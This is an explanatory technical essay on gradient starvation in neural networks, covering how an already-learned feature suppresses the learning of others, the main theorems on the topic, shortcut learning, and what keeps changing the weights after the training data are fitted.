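# Gradient starvation and the persistence of redundant heuristics in trained neural networks

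## Loss, gradients and the argument that redundant heuristics persist

Gradient starvation occurs when a neural network learns one feature slowly or not at all because another feature already accounts for the training examples. A feature is a property of the input that the network can use to predict the answer, such as whiskers in a photograph of a cat. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* for cases where the most frequent features in a dataset hinder the learning of rarer ones that are just as informative.

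A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the function on examples with known answers and adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to those answers. The size of each adjustment depends on how wrong the output still is, so the adjustments become very small once the network fits its training data. The argument that the network will therefore keep the rules it has learned combines two claims. One is that nothing remains to move the network towards a better method, and the other is that nothing remains to merge or remove rules that overlap. Both claims start from the shrinking adjustments, but they need different evidence.

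### Scores, loss and training steps

A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs gives each photograph two logits, one for each answer. A logit is a raw score with no fixed range. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. If a photograph of a cat gets 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the margin is 3. To get probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. With two answers, the correct one has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, so a margin of 3 gives about 0.95.

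In a two-answer problem, the margin is also the logarithm of the odds on the correct answer, so it is natural to add separate pieces of evidence. The essay *Logits log odds and loss for parallel circuits* describes image networks in which one part scores the animal by its nose, another scores it by its ears, and the network sums the two scores. If the nose contributes 2 to the margin and the ears contribute 3, the total is 5. Several mechanisms can therefore raise the score of the same answer at once, each sufficient on its own.

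Cross-entropy loss, the usual training penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. It is about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.05 at 0.95, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The gradient of the loss gives the direction of weight change that increases the loss fastest, and how fast the loss increases in that direction. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction. Each new weight equals the old weight minus η times the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, where η is a small number called the learning rate. The step therefore raises a weight if raising it would lower the loss.

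Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero at each step. If each step removes a thousandth of every weight, a weight of 2 that gets no other updates falls to about 0.74 after a thousand steps. This shrinkage does not depend on whether the network's answers are right or wrong.

### How the error signal shrinks

With two possible answers, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. Its derivative with respect to m is −1/(1 + e^m). The derivative is negative, so a larger margin lowers the loss. Its size, 1/(1 + e^m), is the error signal from that example and equals 1 − p, the probability the network gives to the wrong answer.

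| Margin m | Probability of the correct answer | Error signal 1/(1 + e^m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

The signal never reaches zero at a finite margin, but at a margin of 10 it is about 11,000 times weaker than at a margin of zero. With more than two possible answers, 1 − p plays the same role.

The chain rule turns this into a claim about *other* features. A weight affects the loss on an example only through the logits, so with two answers the slope of the loss with respect to a weight w is the slope of the loss with respect to the margin times the slope of the margin with respect to w. Only the second factor depends on which weight it is, so the same first factor scales the example's contribution to the update of every weight in the network.

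Suppose the margin is m = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures ear shape and x₂ measures whiskers, and both equal 1 on some photograph. One training step on that photograph raises w₂ by η/(1 + e^m). With both weights at zero, the step is 0.5η. If training has already brought w₁ to 5 while w₂ is still zero, the step is 0.0067η, about 75 times smaller, even though whiskers are as informative as before. The equations of Tachet des Combes and colleagues have the same form, where the strength of the more common feature appears in an exponent in the denominator of the rarer feature's growth rate.

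In a network with several layers, the second factor also changes during training and can grow, so the error signal alone does not determine how fast the network learns. Each example also has its own error signal. If the ears are out of frame in a photograph, learning to detect ears does not reduce that photograph's error signal. One feature can therefore starve another only on examples that the first already accounts for.

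Some papers use the term for other mechanisms. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) applies it to language models, which predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Common, easy tokens dominate the total gradient and use up the training effort before the model learns rarer, more important ones. The tokens compete for limited training, but a badly predicted rare token still has a large error signal of its own. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses the term for a less closely related case in reinforcement learning, where a training method that compares several attempts at the same problem learns nothing when they all pass or all fail.

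### Heuristics, circuits and ablation

A heuristic is a simple rule that gives the right answer on some inputs but is not a general method. The essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* proposes heuristics as the basic unit for explaining networks. It gives the example of a rule that adds 5 to the score for "dog" if the features for dog ears and a dog snout are both present. This rule would work on most photographs of dogs but fail on a dog seen from behind.

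Language models also learn rules of this kind. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), models learning to compare entities first relied on how often the entities appeared, then on their position, and finally on the correct algorithm. The phases appeared in models with 163 million to 32 billion weights. Two of the models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights, never moved from relying on position to using the correct algorithm.

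A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) discusses a circuit that continues repeated sequences. For example, if a first name and surname appear together in a text and the first name later appears again, the circuit raises the logit of the surname. According to the paper, circuits form because the gradients for useful ones, though noisy, point on average in a consistent direction, while those for useless ones average out to zero. The gradients that build a circuit come from the model's error, so they shrink as its answers improve.

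Researchers ablate a component, or switch it off, to see what it contributes to the network. Ablation is also the natural test for redundancy, the presence of several mechanisms where fewer would give the same answers on the training data. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a circuit for animacy (roughly, whether a word refers to something alive) in each of four language models, then deleted the circuit's connections and searched the rest of the model for a backup. To count as sufficient, the original circuit had to score at least 0.85 on faithfulness, a measure of how well a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. The best replacement in any of the models scored 0.0004. This is fairly strong evidence against a separate backup, although the deletion would also have disabled any backup that shared connections with the original circuit.

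### The argument, step by step

With these terms the argument for persistence goes as follows.

1. Some of the available features are enough to fit the training data, and the network learns those first.
2. As it does, margins grow and the error signal from the fitted examples shrinks towards zero.
3. The error signal multiplies every weight update, so features not yet learned receive little signal and remain unlearned or weak.
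4. Merging working heuristics, or replacing them with a better method, would also take weight changes, and the same lack of signal leaves them undone.

The standard illustration comes from *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020), which imagines training a network on a book of chess games in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. The network could learn either to play chess or to read the arrows. Both give zero loss on the book, but only chess carries over to a game without arrows. The arrows are simpler, so the network learns them first, and after that the positions yield almost no error signal for learning anything else. The book also contained everything needed to learn chess, and Pezeshki and colleagues object to the network leaving this unused, not to its learning the arrows.

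The example comes from *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2021), which describes two books of puzzles, one marked with arrows and the other with handwritten solutions. The paper attributes the failure partly to people stopping training once the loss is low, so that a pattern not learned by then never will be. This explanation only requires training to end, so it holds even if the signal hasn't vanished. The essay on parallel circuits makes the stronger argument that a network that already classifies everything correctly can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its logits, until the updates are too small to teach it another circuit.

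The strength of step 3 depends on whether "little signal" means no signal. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, argued that gradient descent favours general circuits because many examples reinforce a general circuit and few reinforce a narrow one, so the general circuit eventually takes over. Rohin Shah replied that if memorised answers already had a probability of about 1, the gradients would be zero and the network would stop changing, except perhaps through weight decay. But in grokking, accuracy on unseen data jumps long after the network has fitted its training data, and Shah inferred that the probabilities of the memorised answers in those networks were not that close to 1. Both accounts therefore allow a small signal to change a network substantially if training runs for long enough. Step 3 supports the claim that redundant heuristics change slowly much better than the claim that they never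 change.

A model's failure to learn the correct algorithm doesn't prove gradient starvation either. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* offers a different explanation for the models that kept using the position rule, which is that the correct algorithm may start to reduce the loss only once a model has enough relevant training signal for its capacity. A model below that threshold would fail to learn the algorithm even without a competing heuristic.

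### Failing to learn and failing to remove

Steps 3 and 4 are distinct conclusions. Failure to learn means that a useful feature never gets a working circuit because the network learned another feature first. Failure to remove means that a circuit stays after it has become unnecessary. In the chess case, a network that reads arrows and cannot play is an example of failure to learn. If the network eventually learns chess, it may still read arrows, and testing it on a position with a misleading arrow would show whether it does.

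If a heuristic is right on every training example, strengthening it always raises the margin, so the gradient always pushes towards strengthening it, however many other circuits do the same job. Cross-entropy loss alone therefore never creates pressure to remove the heuristic. A small gradient is not the reason, because a larger one would strengthen the heuristic faster.

Suppose a heuristic adds 3 to the margin on the nine-tenths of examples where it is right and subtracts 3 on the rest, and a general method learned later adds 8 everywhere. The margins are then 11 and 5. The error signal is about 0.000017 on examples where the heuristic is right and 0.0067 where it is wrong, so the minority now outweighs the majority. The average push on the heuristic's strength is about 0.00065 downwards, whereas early in training, with every margin near zero, it was 0.4 upwards. The gradient therefore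 weakens the heuristic, but starvation protects it by making this push roughly six hundred times weaker than the one that built it.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses the term "vestigial circuits" for mechanisms that a network needs only early in training. Its authors suspect that one such circuit, a rule based only on the first symbol of a sequence, has no detectable effect on data like the training set but determines some models' answers on out-of-distribution data, meaning kinds of input absent from training. If so, ordinary accuracy figures would not show that the circuit was still there.

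Step 4 also assumes that only the error signal moves the weights, an assumption step 3 barely needs. Weight decay moves them too, and it does not fade as the loss falls. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) states that a neuron drops out of use when its credit, the error-driven part of its update, is small relative to the part that does not come from the gradient. A tiny error signal might therefore speed up the removal of an unneeded circuit, because it does little to maintain the circuit against decay.

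### Few features or many mechanisms

Gradient starvation is an awkward explanation for redundancy. It predicts that a network will learn few features because the first adequate one suppresses the rest, as theorems show for simplified networks. Redundancy means that a network has many mechanisms where fewer would do, and complete starvation would leave no extra mechanisms to consolidate.

Yet several papers describe redundancy in trained networks. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw the same image of a skull, one trained by gradient descent and the other produced by an open-ended evolutionary search. The network trained by gradient descent was far more disorganised inside. The researchers hypothesise that conventional training tends to split a single concept into disconnected pieces that do the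 same job in different contexts, which they liken to copied and pasted code. They present the extension from this one small image to large models as a conjecture. Still, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* reports bags of overlapping heuristics in language models doing arithmetic, and *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports them in a model trained on the board game Othello.

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* gives the clearest example of the tension. It describes a network trained on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a pattern carrying the same label. Either cue was enough to solve the task, and the two were matched for difficulty. The network learned both at comparable rates, whereas it should have settled on one if the first adequate feature always starved the second.

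## Proofs that a fast-learned feature slows the learning of others

The earliest theorem on gradient starvation compares a feature that appears in every example of a class with one that appears in only some of them. Later theorems cover features that differ in strength, or equally good features where the outcome depends on the network's random starting weights. All show that one feature can hold back the learning of another, but they differ on how much. Those differences partly explain why the network trained on digits and patterns learned both cues.

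### A common feature and a rare one

Tachet des Combes and colleagues analyse a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Every example of class 1 contains feature A, and a fraction q of them also contain feature B. Examples of class 2 contain neither, so either feature is enough to identify class 1. Both features feed into the same neuron, with weights α and β, and an output weight v connects the neuron to the final score. The margin is v(α + β) for an example with both features and vα for an example with A alone.

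With very small training steps, the two weights grow at these rates:

dα/dt = q · v/(1 + e^(v(α+β))) + (1 − q) · v/(1 + e^(vα))

dβ/dt = q · v/(1 + e^(v(α+β)))

The gradient for feature A's weight, α, contains the same term as the gradient for B's weight, β, plus a second term from the examples that lack B. Those examples have smaller margins, so their error signal is at least as large as that of the examples with B. Replacing it with the smaller signal gives the lower bound dα/dt ≥ (1/q) · dβ/dt. The common feature's weight therefore always grows at least 1/q times as fast as the rare one's. If it also starts at least 1/q times as large, it remains at least 1/q times as large.

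Suppose training stops when examples with A alone reach a margin M. An example with B alone then has a margin of at most qM, so the network gives it a probability of at most 1/(1 + e^(−qM)) of belonging to class 1 (Theorem 6.1 in the paper). If B occurs in 10% of the class (q = 0.1) and training stops at 99.99% confidence, M is ln(0.9999/0.0001) = 9.21 and qM is 0.921. The bound is then 71.5% (rounded to 72% in the paper), even though B predicts the class perfectly. If B occurs in 1% of the class, the bound drops to 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. If B occurs in half the class, the bound is 99%, so the theorem is restrictive only for rare features.

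Violating the condition on the starting weights loosens the bound only slightly if those weights are small, because the inequality between the growth rates means that α − β/q never decreases. The other assumptions are more restrictive. Any two examples of the same class must point in broadly the same direction, examples of different classes must not, and each neuron must respond to only one class from the start. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out a large part of what happens in deep networks.

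The factor q comes from frequency alone, and would be the same if every example had an equal error signal. This is a case of starvation because B never occurs without A, so the growth of A weakens the error signal on every example from which the network could learn B. The bound loosens with further training, because the inequality holds at every moment. If training continued until the error on A was one in a billion, the theorem would allow up to 89% confidence on B.

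### Two features in every example

A feature can starve even if it occurs in every example. Suppose two features are always present and differ only in strength, meaning the size of the number that enters the network. The first has strength 1 and the second has strength a. Each feature passes through its own path of two weights in a row, which multiplies the feature by the product of those weights. This product is u₁ for the first path and u₂ for the second, so the margin m is u₁ + a·u₂. Both products start at 0.001, and the two weights within each path are equal.

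Each weight grows in proportion to the error signal, the feature's strength and the other weight in its path. The products therefore grow at these rates:

du₁/dt = 2u₁/(1 + e^m)

du₂/dt = 2a·u₂/(1 + e^m)

Dividing one equation by the other removes the error signal and leaves u₂/0.001 = (u₁/0.001)^a. With a = 0.5, when the first product grows by a factor of 1,000, the second grows only by a factor of 32 (the square root of 1,000). Combining this relation with u₁ + a·u₂ = 7 gives the values of u₁ and u₂ at a margin of 7, where the network is 99.9% confident.

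| Strength of the second feature (a) | First path's product | Second path's product | Second path's contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.96 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| 0.9 | 5.06 | 2.16 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

When the first path is ablated, the second gives the right answer a probability of 51% with a = 0.5, so the network has in effect not learned the second feature. The probability rises to 87% with a = 0.9 and 97% with a = 1. The second path is therefore starved when it learns much more slowly than the first, but the two become redundant when they learn at equal speed. Tachet des Combes and colleagues cover the equal-speed case for any number of paths in their appendix. Every path grows at the same relative rate, so each keeps its initial share.

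The effect is so severe because each feature passes through two weights in a row. If each feature passed through a single weight starting at zero, the second feature's weight would always be *a* times the first's, and a feature half as strong would supply a fifth of the margin instead of 0.6%. The effect also depends on the small starting values. If both products started at 0.1 instead of 0.001, the weaker feature would contribute 0.41 at a margin of 7, about ten times as much.

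More training hardly strengthens the weaker feature. Tachet des Combes and colleagues give a formula for the time a single path needs to reach a given margin, ½∫(1 + e^u)/u du, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With a = 0.5, the second path contributes so little that the formula is accurate to within half a per cent. The network reaches a margin of 7 after about 104 units of time and a margin of 14 after about 46,700, roughly 450 times as long. Between those two points, the weaker feature's logit rises only from 0.042 to 0.059. The stronger feature is what holds it back, since the weaker feature trained alone would reach a margin of 7 in about 208 units.

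The error signal cancels out of the relation between the two paths, so its shrinking can't cause the second path to fall behind. Another loss would move the network along the same curve but stop it at a different point. The hinge loss, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues also analyse, keeps the error signal at full strength until the margin reaches 1 and then cuts it to zero. In this example, it would leave the weaker feature with a logit of 0.016. The second path falls behind because it grows more slowly, and the shrinking error signal then prevents it from catching up in any reasonable time.

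### Starvation at the end of training

These results describe a network at the moment training stops. *Gradient Starvation* instead defines the phenomenon by the solution training would converge to, so a feature that starves in this sense stays starved however long training lasts. Cross-entropy loss alone has no finite optimum once a network can fit all its data, because larger margins always lower the loss. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, which acts as weight decay and gives the loss a finite optimum.

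They also linearise the network, treating its output as a weighted sum in which only the weights vary. This is a good approximation for extremely wide networks, whose individual weights barely move during training. The theory of such networks is called neural tangent kernel theory. The network has a single output, whose sign determines which of two classes it predicts.

The next step is to list how sensitive the output is to each weight on each example, with the sign reversed for one of the classes. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up such a table, splits it into perpendicular directions. Direction j has a strength sⱼ and a number Uᵢⱼ for how much it counts in example i. These directions are what the paper calls features. The network's response to feature j is zⱼ, and the margin on example i is the sum of Uᵢⱼzⱼ over all features. With zⱼ∗ as the response at the optimum,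 feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ∗/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

that is, if making feature i stronger lowers the network's final response to feature j.

Features here are directions in the decomposition, which need not correspond to visible cues such as ears and whiskers. If two cues occur together in every example and in the same proportions, the decomposition merges them into one direction, and the definition, which compares separate features, does not apply. The theorem therefore covers only features that partly overlap, which excludes perfectly redundant cues like those in the two-path example.

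To find the optimum, Pezeshki and colleagues rewrite the loss. For any margin m, the loss log(1 + e^(−m)) equals the largest value that H(r) − rm can take for r between 0 and 1, where H(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r). The maximum lies at r = 1/(1 + e^m), so r is just the example's error signal. The rewritten loss is linear in the margins, apart from the weight penalty, which makes it easy to solve for the best weights. The result is

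zⱼ∗ = (sⱼ²/λ) · Σᵢ Uᵢⱼrᵢ.

The final response to a feature is thus a sum of the errors that remain on the examples containing it. If feature 1 becomes stronger, it raises the margins on the examples it shares with feature 2. The errors on those examples then shrink, which reduces the response to feature 2.

The paper studies this system by letting the error signals move, instead of the weights. Each one follows

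drᵢ/dt = η[ln((1 − rᵢ)/rᵢ) − (1/λ) · Σₖ Kᵢₖrₖ],

where Kᵢₖ measures how far learning from example k changes the margin on example i. In matrix form, K is US²Uᵀ. The first term in the brackets is the margin that would produce the error rᵢ, and the second is the margin the weights actually produce. The system comes to rest when the two agree. These "dual" dynamics end at the same point as ordinary training but do not follow the same path there, as the authors point out. They therefore show where the network ends up and not how quickly it learns each feature.

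Theorem 2 treats two features and two examples. Each feature belongs mainly to one example, but the stronger one also counts slightly, by an amount δ, towards the other feature's example. The theorem shows that dz₂∗/d(s₁²) is negative, meaning that the learned response to the weaker feature, z₂∗, falls as the strength of the other feature, s₁, increases. The proof solves the case δ = 0 and then works out the effect of a small δ to first order, using an approximation that requires the remaining errors to be small. The derivative is −δ times a factor that is positive when s₁ exceeds s₂ and zero when they are equal, so starvation in this setting needs both an overlap and a difference in strength. If the stronger feature instead counted slightly against the other example, then by the same formula strengthening it would increase the response to the weaker feature, which would have to compensate.

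The derivative in the theorem is negative, but it can be small. The paper's appendix illustrates the theorem with a larger overlap, in which the entries of U are 0.8 and 0.6 in size, s₂ is 2, and s₁ rises from 2 to 6. In the exact solution with λ = 1, the response to the stronger feature rises from 1.46 to 3.62, and the response to the weaker falls from 0.21 to 0.16. This is starvation by the paper's definition, but the response to the weaker feature falls by only about a quarter when s₁² increases ninefold. The theorem shows that the features compete at the optimum, but it doesn't show that the weaker one goes unlearned.

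### Why a penalty on the logits decouples features

The same analysis suggests a remedy, which Pezeshki and colleagues call spectral decoupling. It replaces the penalty on squared weights with a penalty on squared logits. The network here has one output, so its square equals the square of the margin, and the total loss becomes

Σᵢ [ln(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2)mᵢ²].

Each term now depends only on the margin of one example. If the network is flexible enough to set the margins independently, every margin settles where λmᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)), regardless of how strong the example's features are. With λ = 0.01, every margin is about 3.36, which corresponds to a probability of 97%. The responses zⱼ depend only on these margins and on U, so a change in s₁ no longer affects z₂. In the dual equation, an S⁻² from the new penalty cancels the S² inside K, so each error signal evolves independently of the others.

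Informally, a network midway through training can lower its loss on an example by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. The penalty reduces the gain from extra confidence, so learning the new feature becomes the better option. Pezeshki and colleagues also report gains in ordinary image networks, where the linear approximation doesn't hold.

But the penalty equalises margins between examples, which helps a starved feature only if some examples need that feature. In the two-path example, every input contains both features. The logit penalty would stop the margin at 3.36, but until then the two products would still follow u₂/0.001 = (u₁/0.001)^a. With a = 0.5, the weaker feature would end with a logit of about 0.03. The data contain no evidence that the network should have learned the second path, and limiting the network's confidence doesn't add any.

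### Equally good features and random starting weights

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proves that starvation can occur between equally useful features. A network can recognise a car by its headlights, wheels or windows. Most photographs show all three, but one taken from the front may not show the wheels. The paper calls this a multi-view structure, and its formal version gives every class two features. Most examples contain both at full strength, but a small fraction μ, the single-view examples, contain one at full strength and the other only weakly.

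The network has two layers, starts from random weights, and is trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss. By Theorem 1, if there are many classes, then with probability close to 1 the network classifies every training example correctly but has an error rate between 0.49μ and 0.51μ on new data. It gets almost exactly half of the single-view examples wrong because, for nearly every class, it has learned only one of the two features. The starting weights determine which one. The result still holds with mild weight decay.

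As a simplified example of how this happens, suppose that 80% of the examples in each class contain both features, 10% only the first and 10% only the second. The network quickly learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the examples correctly. Those examples then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the remaining 10% are too few to teach the network the other feature, so it memorises them from incidental noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data. This is a stronger failure than in the two-path example, because the training set here does contain examples that need the missing feature.

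Equally good features lead to starvation here but to redundancy in the two-path example because growth depends differently on current size. Allen-Zhu and Li use a smoothed ReLU whose output, for small inputs, rises with the fourth power of the input. Early in training, a weight therefore grows at a rate proportional to its cube. If two weights x and y obey dx/dt = cx³ and dy/dt = cy³, then 1/y² − 1/x² stays constant. If x starts 10% larger than y, then by the time x has grown enormously, y has reached only 2.4 times its starting value. In the two-path example, growth is proportional to size, so a 10% lead stays at 10%. Whether equally good features coexist thus depends on details of the network as well as on the data.

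A single network has enough capacity to learn the features it misses. Allen-Zhu and Li's Theorem 2 concerns an ensemble, the average output of several networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Together, the networks learn both features of every class, and the ensemble's error falls to at most 0.001μ. Theorem 3 concerns a single new network of the same design, trained to match both the ensemble's outputs and the correct answers, a procedure known as knowledge distillation. This network's error also falls to 0.001μ, so it must have learned both features.

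Distillation works because it restores the missing error signal. Examples of one class often contain faint traces of another, such as a car headlight that looks a little like a cat's eye. The ensemble gives "cat" a slightly higher score because of that trace. A network that hasn't learned the relevant cat feature doesn't, so its output differs from its target even though it correctly answers "car", and it can remove the difference only by learning the feature.

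The paper's experiments on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, fit this account. For one standard image network, single copies averaged 76.4% accuracy on new images, an ensemble of ten reached 81.1%, and a single network distilled from the ensemble reached 79.0%. Training the sum of ten networks as one model gave only 73.2%. Starvation may explain this lower accuracy. Networks trained separately each have their own error signal, but the parts of a joint model share one, which fades for all of them once their sum fits the data.

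Linearised networks behaved differently in a test on the ten-class version of the dataset. The best single linearised network scored 69.2%, the ensemble 73.3%, the jointly trained sum 74.7% and distillation 68.8%. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a linearised network can only select among features fixed by its starting weights, whereas a real one creates features during training. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on Theorem 2 of *Gradient Starvation*, which concerns that kind of selection.

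### Shortcuts that sometimes fail

In all these models, the learned feature is right whenever it appears at full strength. Much of the later theory studies a shortcut that usually agrees with the correct answer but sometimes contradicts it, alongside a harder "core" feature that is always right. The examples where the shortcut fails keep producing an error signal, which changes the conclusion.

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) calculates how much a learned shortcut weakens the push towards the core feature. Let c be the share of examples on which the shortcut is wrong. A network that relies on the shortcut alone minimises its loss by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 1 − c. The error signal is then c on the examples where the shortcut is right and 1 − c where it is wrong, which averages to (1 − c)c + c(1 − c) = 2c(1 − c). The error signal was 0.5 on every example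 before any learning, so the push towards the core feature has fallen to 4c(1 − c) times its original size. That is 36% if the shortcut fails on a tenth of the examples and 4% if it fails on a hundredth. The push vanishes only if the shortcut never fails. The calculation assumes that one part of the network has fully learned the shortcut and the rest has barely started learning, which the paper shows in experiments but doesn't prove.

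The same framework can be used to work out whether the shortcut later disappears. Suppose the network has learned the core feature, which contributes γ to every margin, while the shortcut adds σ where it is right and subtracts σ where it is wrong. At γ = 0 the best value of σ is ln((1 − c)/c), which is 2.2 for c = 0.1. This value falls as γ grows. Qiu and colleagues put its limit at zero, but setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a limit of ½ ln((1 − c)/c), or 1.1 for c = 0.1. The shortcut therefore persists because keeping it at no less than half its original strength lowers the cross-entropy loss, however confident the network becomes in the core feature, and not because it lacks a gradient.

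In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) train both layers of a ReLU network at once, without linearisation or the assumption that the network divides into parts. Each input consists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct answer depends on whether the first two numbers differ (their XOR), which neither number reveals alone. The third number is the shortcut, and the rest are noise.

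Their proof divides training into phases. At first the weights for both features grow exponentially, and the shortcut has a head start by a factor of about the square root of d but doesn't yet suppress XOR. Once the shortcut produces large margins, the bound on XOR's growth gains a factor that shrinks exponentially as the average margin rises. The main theorem covers a training run about as long as a network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. By the end of that run, accuracy is close to 100% where the shortcut is right and close to 0% where it is wrong.

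That theorem requires the share of counterexamples to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d as d grows. When the share stays fixed, the shortcut grows until errors on the counterexamples counteract its growth, and the network can then learn XOR. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with 100 inputs, ten hidden neurons and enough counterexamples, several neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut.

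The proof for this case covers only an idealised single neuron, in which the XOR weight grows at the rate 2c(1 − c) · ln((1 − c)/c), where c is the share of counterexamples to the shortcut. If that weight starts at 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 13 time units when c is 0.1, about 59 when c is 0.01 and about 400 when c is 0.001. So a shortcut with a fixed share of counterexamples delays the better method, and the delay grows without limit as the counterexamples become rarer.

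Two other papers examine what determines whether a network comes to rely on the shortcut or the core feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) returns to linearised networks. For the shortcut to lead early in training, its strength multiplied by 2α − 1 must exceed the strength of the core feature, where α is how often the shortcut agrees with the answer. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time must therefore be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models the training examples as players in a game, each reinforcing the part of the network that serves it. In this model, an early lead for the shortcut doesn't determine the outcome, because noise in the data and in the training steps keeps changing the balance between the features. Like Qiu and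 colleagues, though, it assumes that different parts of the network specialise in different features.

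## What still changes the weights after the data are fitted

Whether the weights keep changing after a network fits its training data depends first on the loss function. Some losses give no gradient on solved examples, so the premise of the persistence argument holds for them. Cross-entropy always leaves a small gradient. Noise and weight decay also change the weights and can merge or remove mechanisms, but only slowly and under certain conditions.

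### Training signals on solved examples

The hinge loss fits the premise best because its error signal is zero once the margin reaches 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that, under cross-entropy, the output of their small network never stops growing, but grows no faster than the logarithm of the training time.

Squared error gives each output a target number, and the signal is proportional to the distance from that target. In a linear model, each unit of time removes the same fraction of the remaining error. The signal also changes sign when the output overshoots, which never happens under cross-entropy. If two heuristics each supply the whole target, their sum is twice the target, and squared error weakens both until the total is right. After that, the loss is the same however the total is split between them.

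| Training method | Signal from a solved example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | Exactly zero once the margin reaches 1 | Learning on that example stops |
| Cross-entropy | About e^(−m) at margin m | The margin grows like the logarithm of time |
| Squared error | Proportional to the remaining error | The output settles at its target |
| Group-based reinforcement learning | Exactly zero if all sampled answers succeed | That group changes nothing |

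Group-based reinforcement learning compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same problem, so a group with equal rewards gives no gradient. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* measured how often this happens when a model with 9 billion weights trains on school mathematics problems, with four answers per problem. Of 800 logged groups, 69.25% gave no gradient: 54.75% had only wrong answers and 14.5% had only right ones. Most of the groups without a gradient therefore came from problems the model could not yet solve, whereas the persistence argument concerns data the model has already fitted.

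The zero update is also temporary. With four answers per problem, a model that is right 99% of the time still produces a group with both right and wrong answers on about one visit in 25, and larger groups are mixed more often. Using eight answers instead of four raised the trained model's accuracy from 28.4% to 81.7%. Scoring every right answer +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the rest of the group, gave 73.8% with four answers and 85.8% with eight. Even with this scoring, the average update shrinks as the success probability approaches 1, because it is proportional to the slope of that probability, which flattens out.

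### Growing margins

The small push that cross-entropy leaves has a consistent direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked it out for a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, on data that such a model can classify perfectly. After t steps of gradient descent the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the smallest weight vector, by the sum of its squared entries, that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, so in the long run the weights point in the direction of ŵ wherever they started. This happens because an example with a margin of 5 has an error signal about 150 times as strong as one with a margin of 10, so eventually only the examples with the smallest margins have any influence. The direction matters because, as *On the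 Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out, infinitely many directions classify the training data perfectly when there are more inputs than examples, and some of them do much better than others on new data.

If every example contains one feature of strength 1 and another of strength a, the smallest weights that reach a given margin are in the proportion 1 to a. A linear model with one weight per feature, starting at zero, keeps this proportion throughout training, so it keeps both features. In theory it would recover a feature it had missed, because the proportion its weights approach does not depend on their starting values.

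In practice the recovery takes far too long. The loss falls like 1/t, but the distance from the final direction falls only like 1/log t. For example, two equally strong features should end up with equal shares of the margin. If the first starts with a weight of 5 and the second with a weight of 0, both weights grow at the same rate, and the second feature supplies a quarter of the margin after about 11,000 units of time (steps multiplied by the learning rate). It supplies 45% only when the margin reaches 50, which takes more than 10²¹ units.

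When a model's weights multiply each other, the smallest weights that achieve a given margin are distributed differently. In the two-path example, a path with product u consists of two weights of size √u, whose squares add up to 2u. Reaching a margin M requires a sum of squares of 2M through the stronger feature alone or 2M/a through the weaker one alone, so the smallest weights use only the stronger feature. Soudry and colleagues describe follow-up work in which, under extra assumptions, gradient descent on models of this product form also tends towards the smallest weights that achieve the margin. In that case, the starved path would stay starved however much the margin grew.

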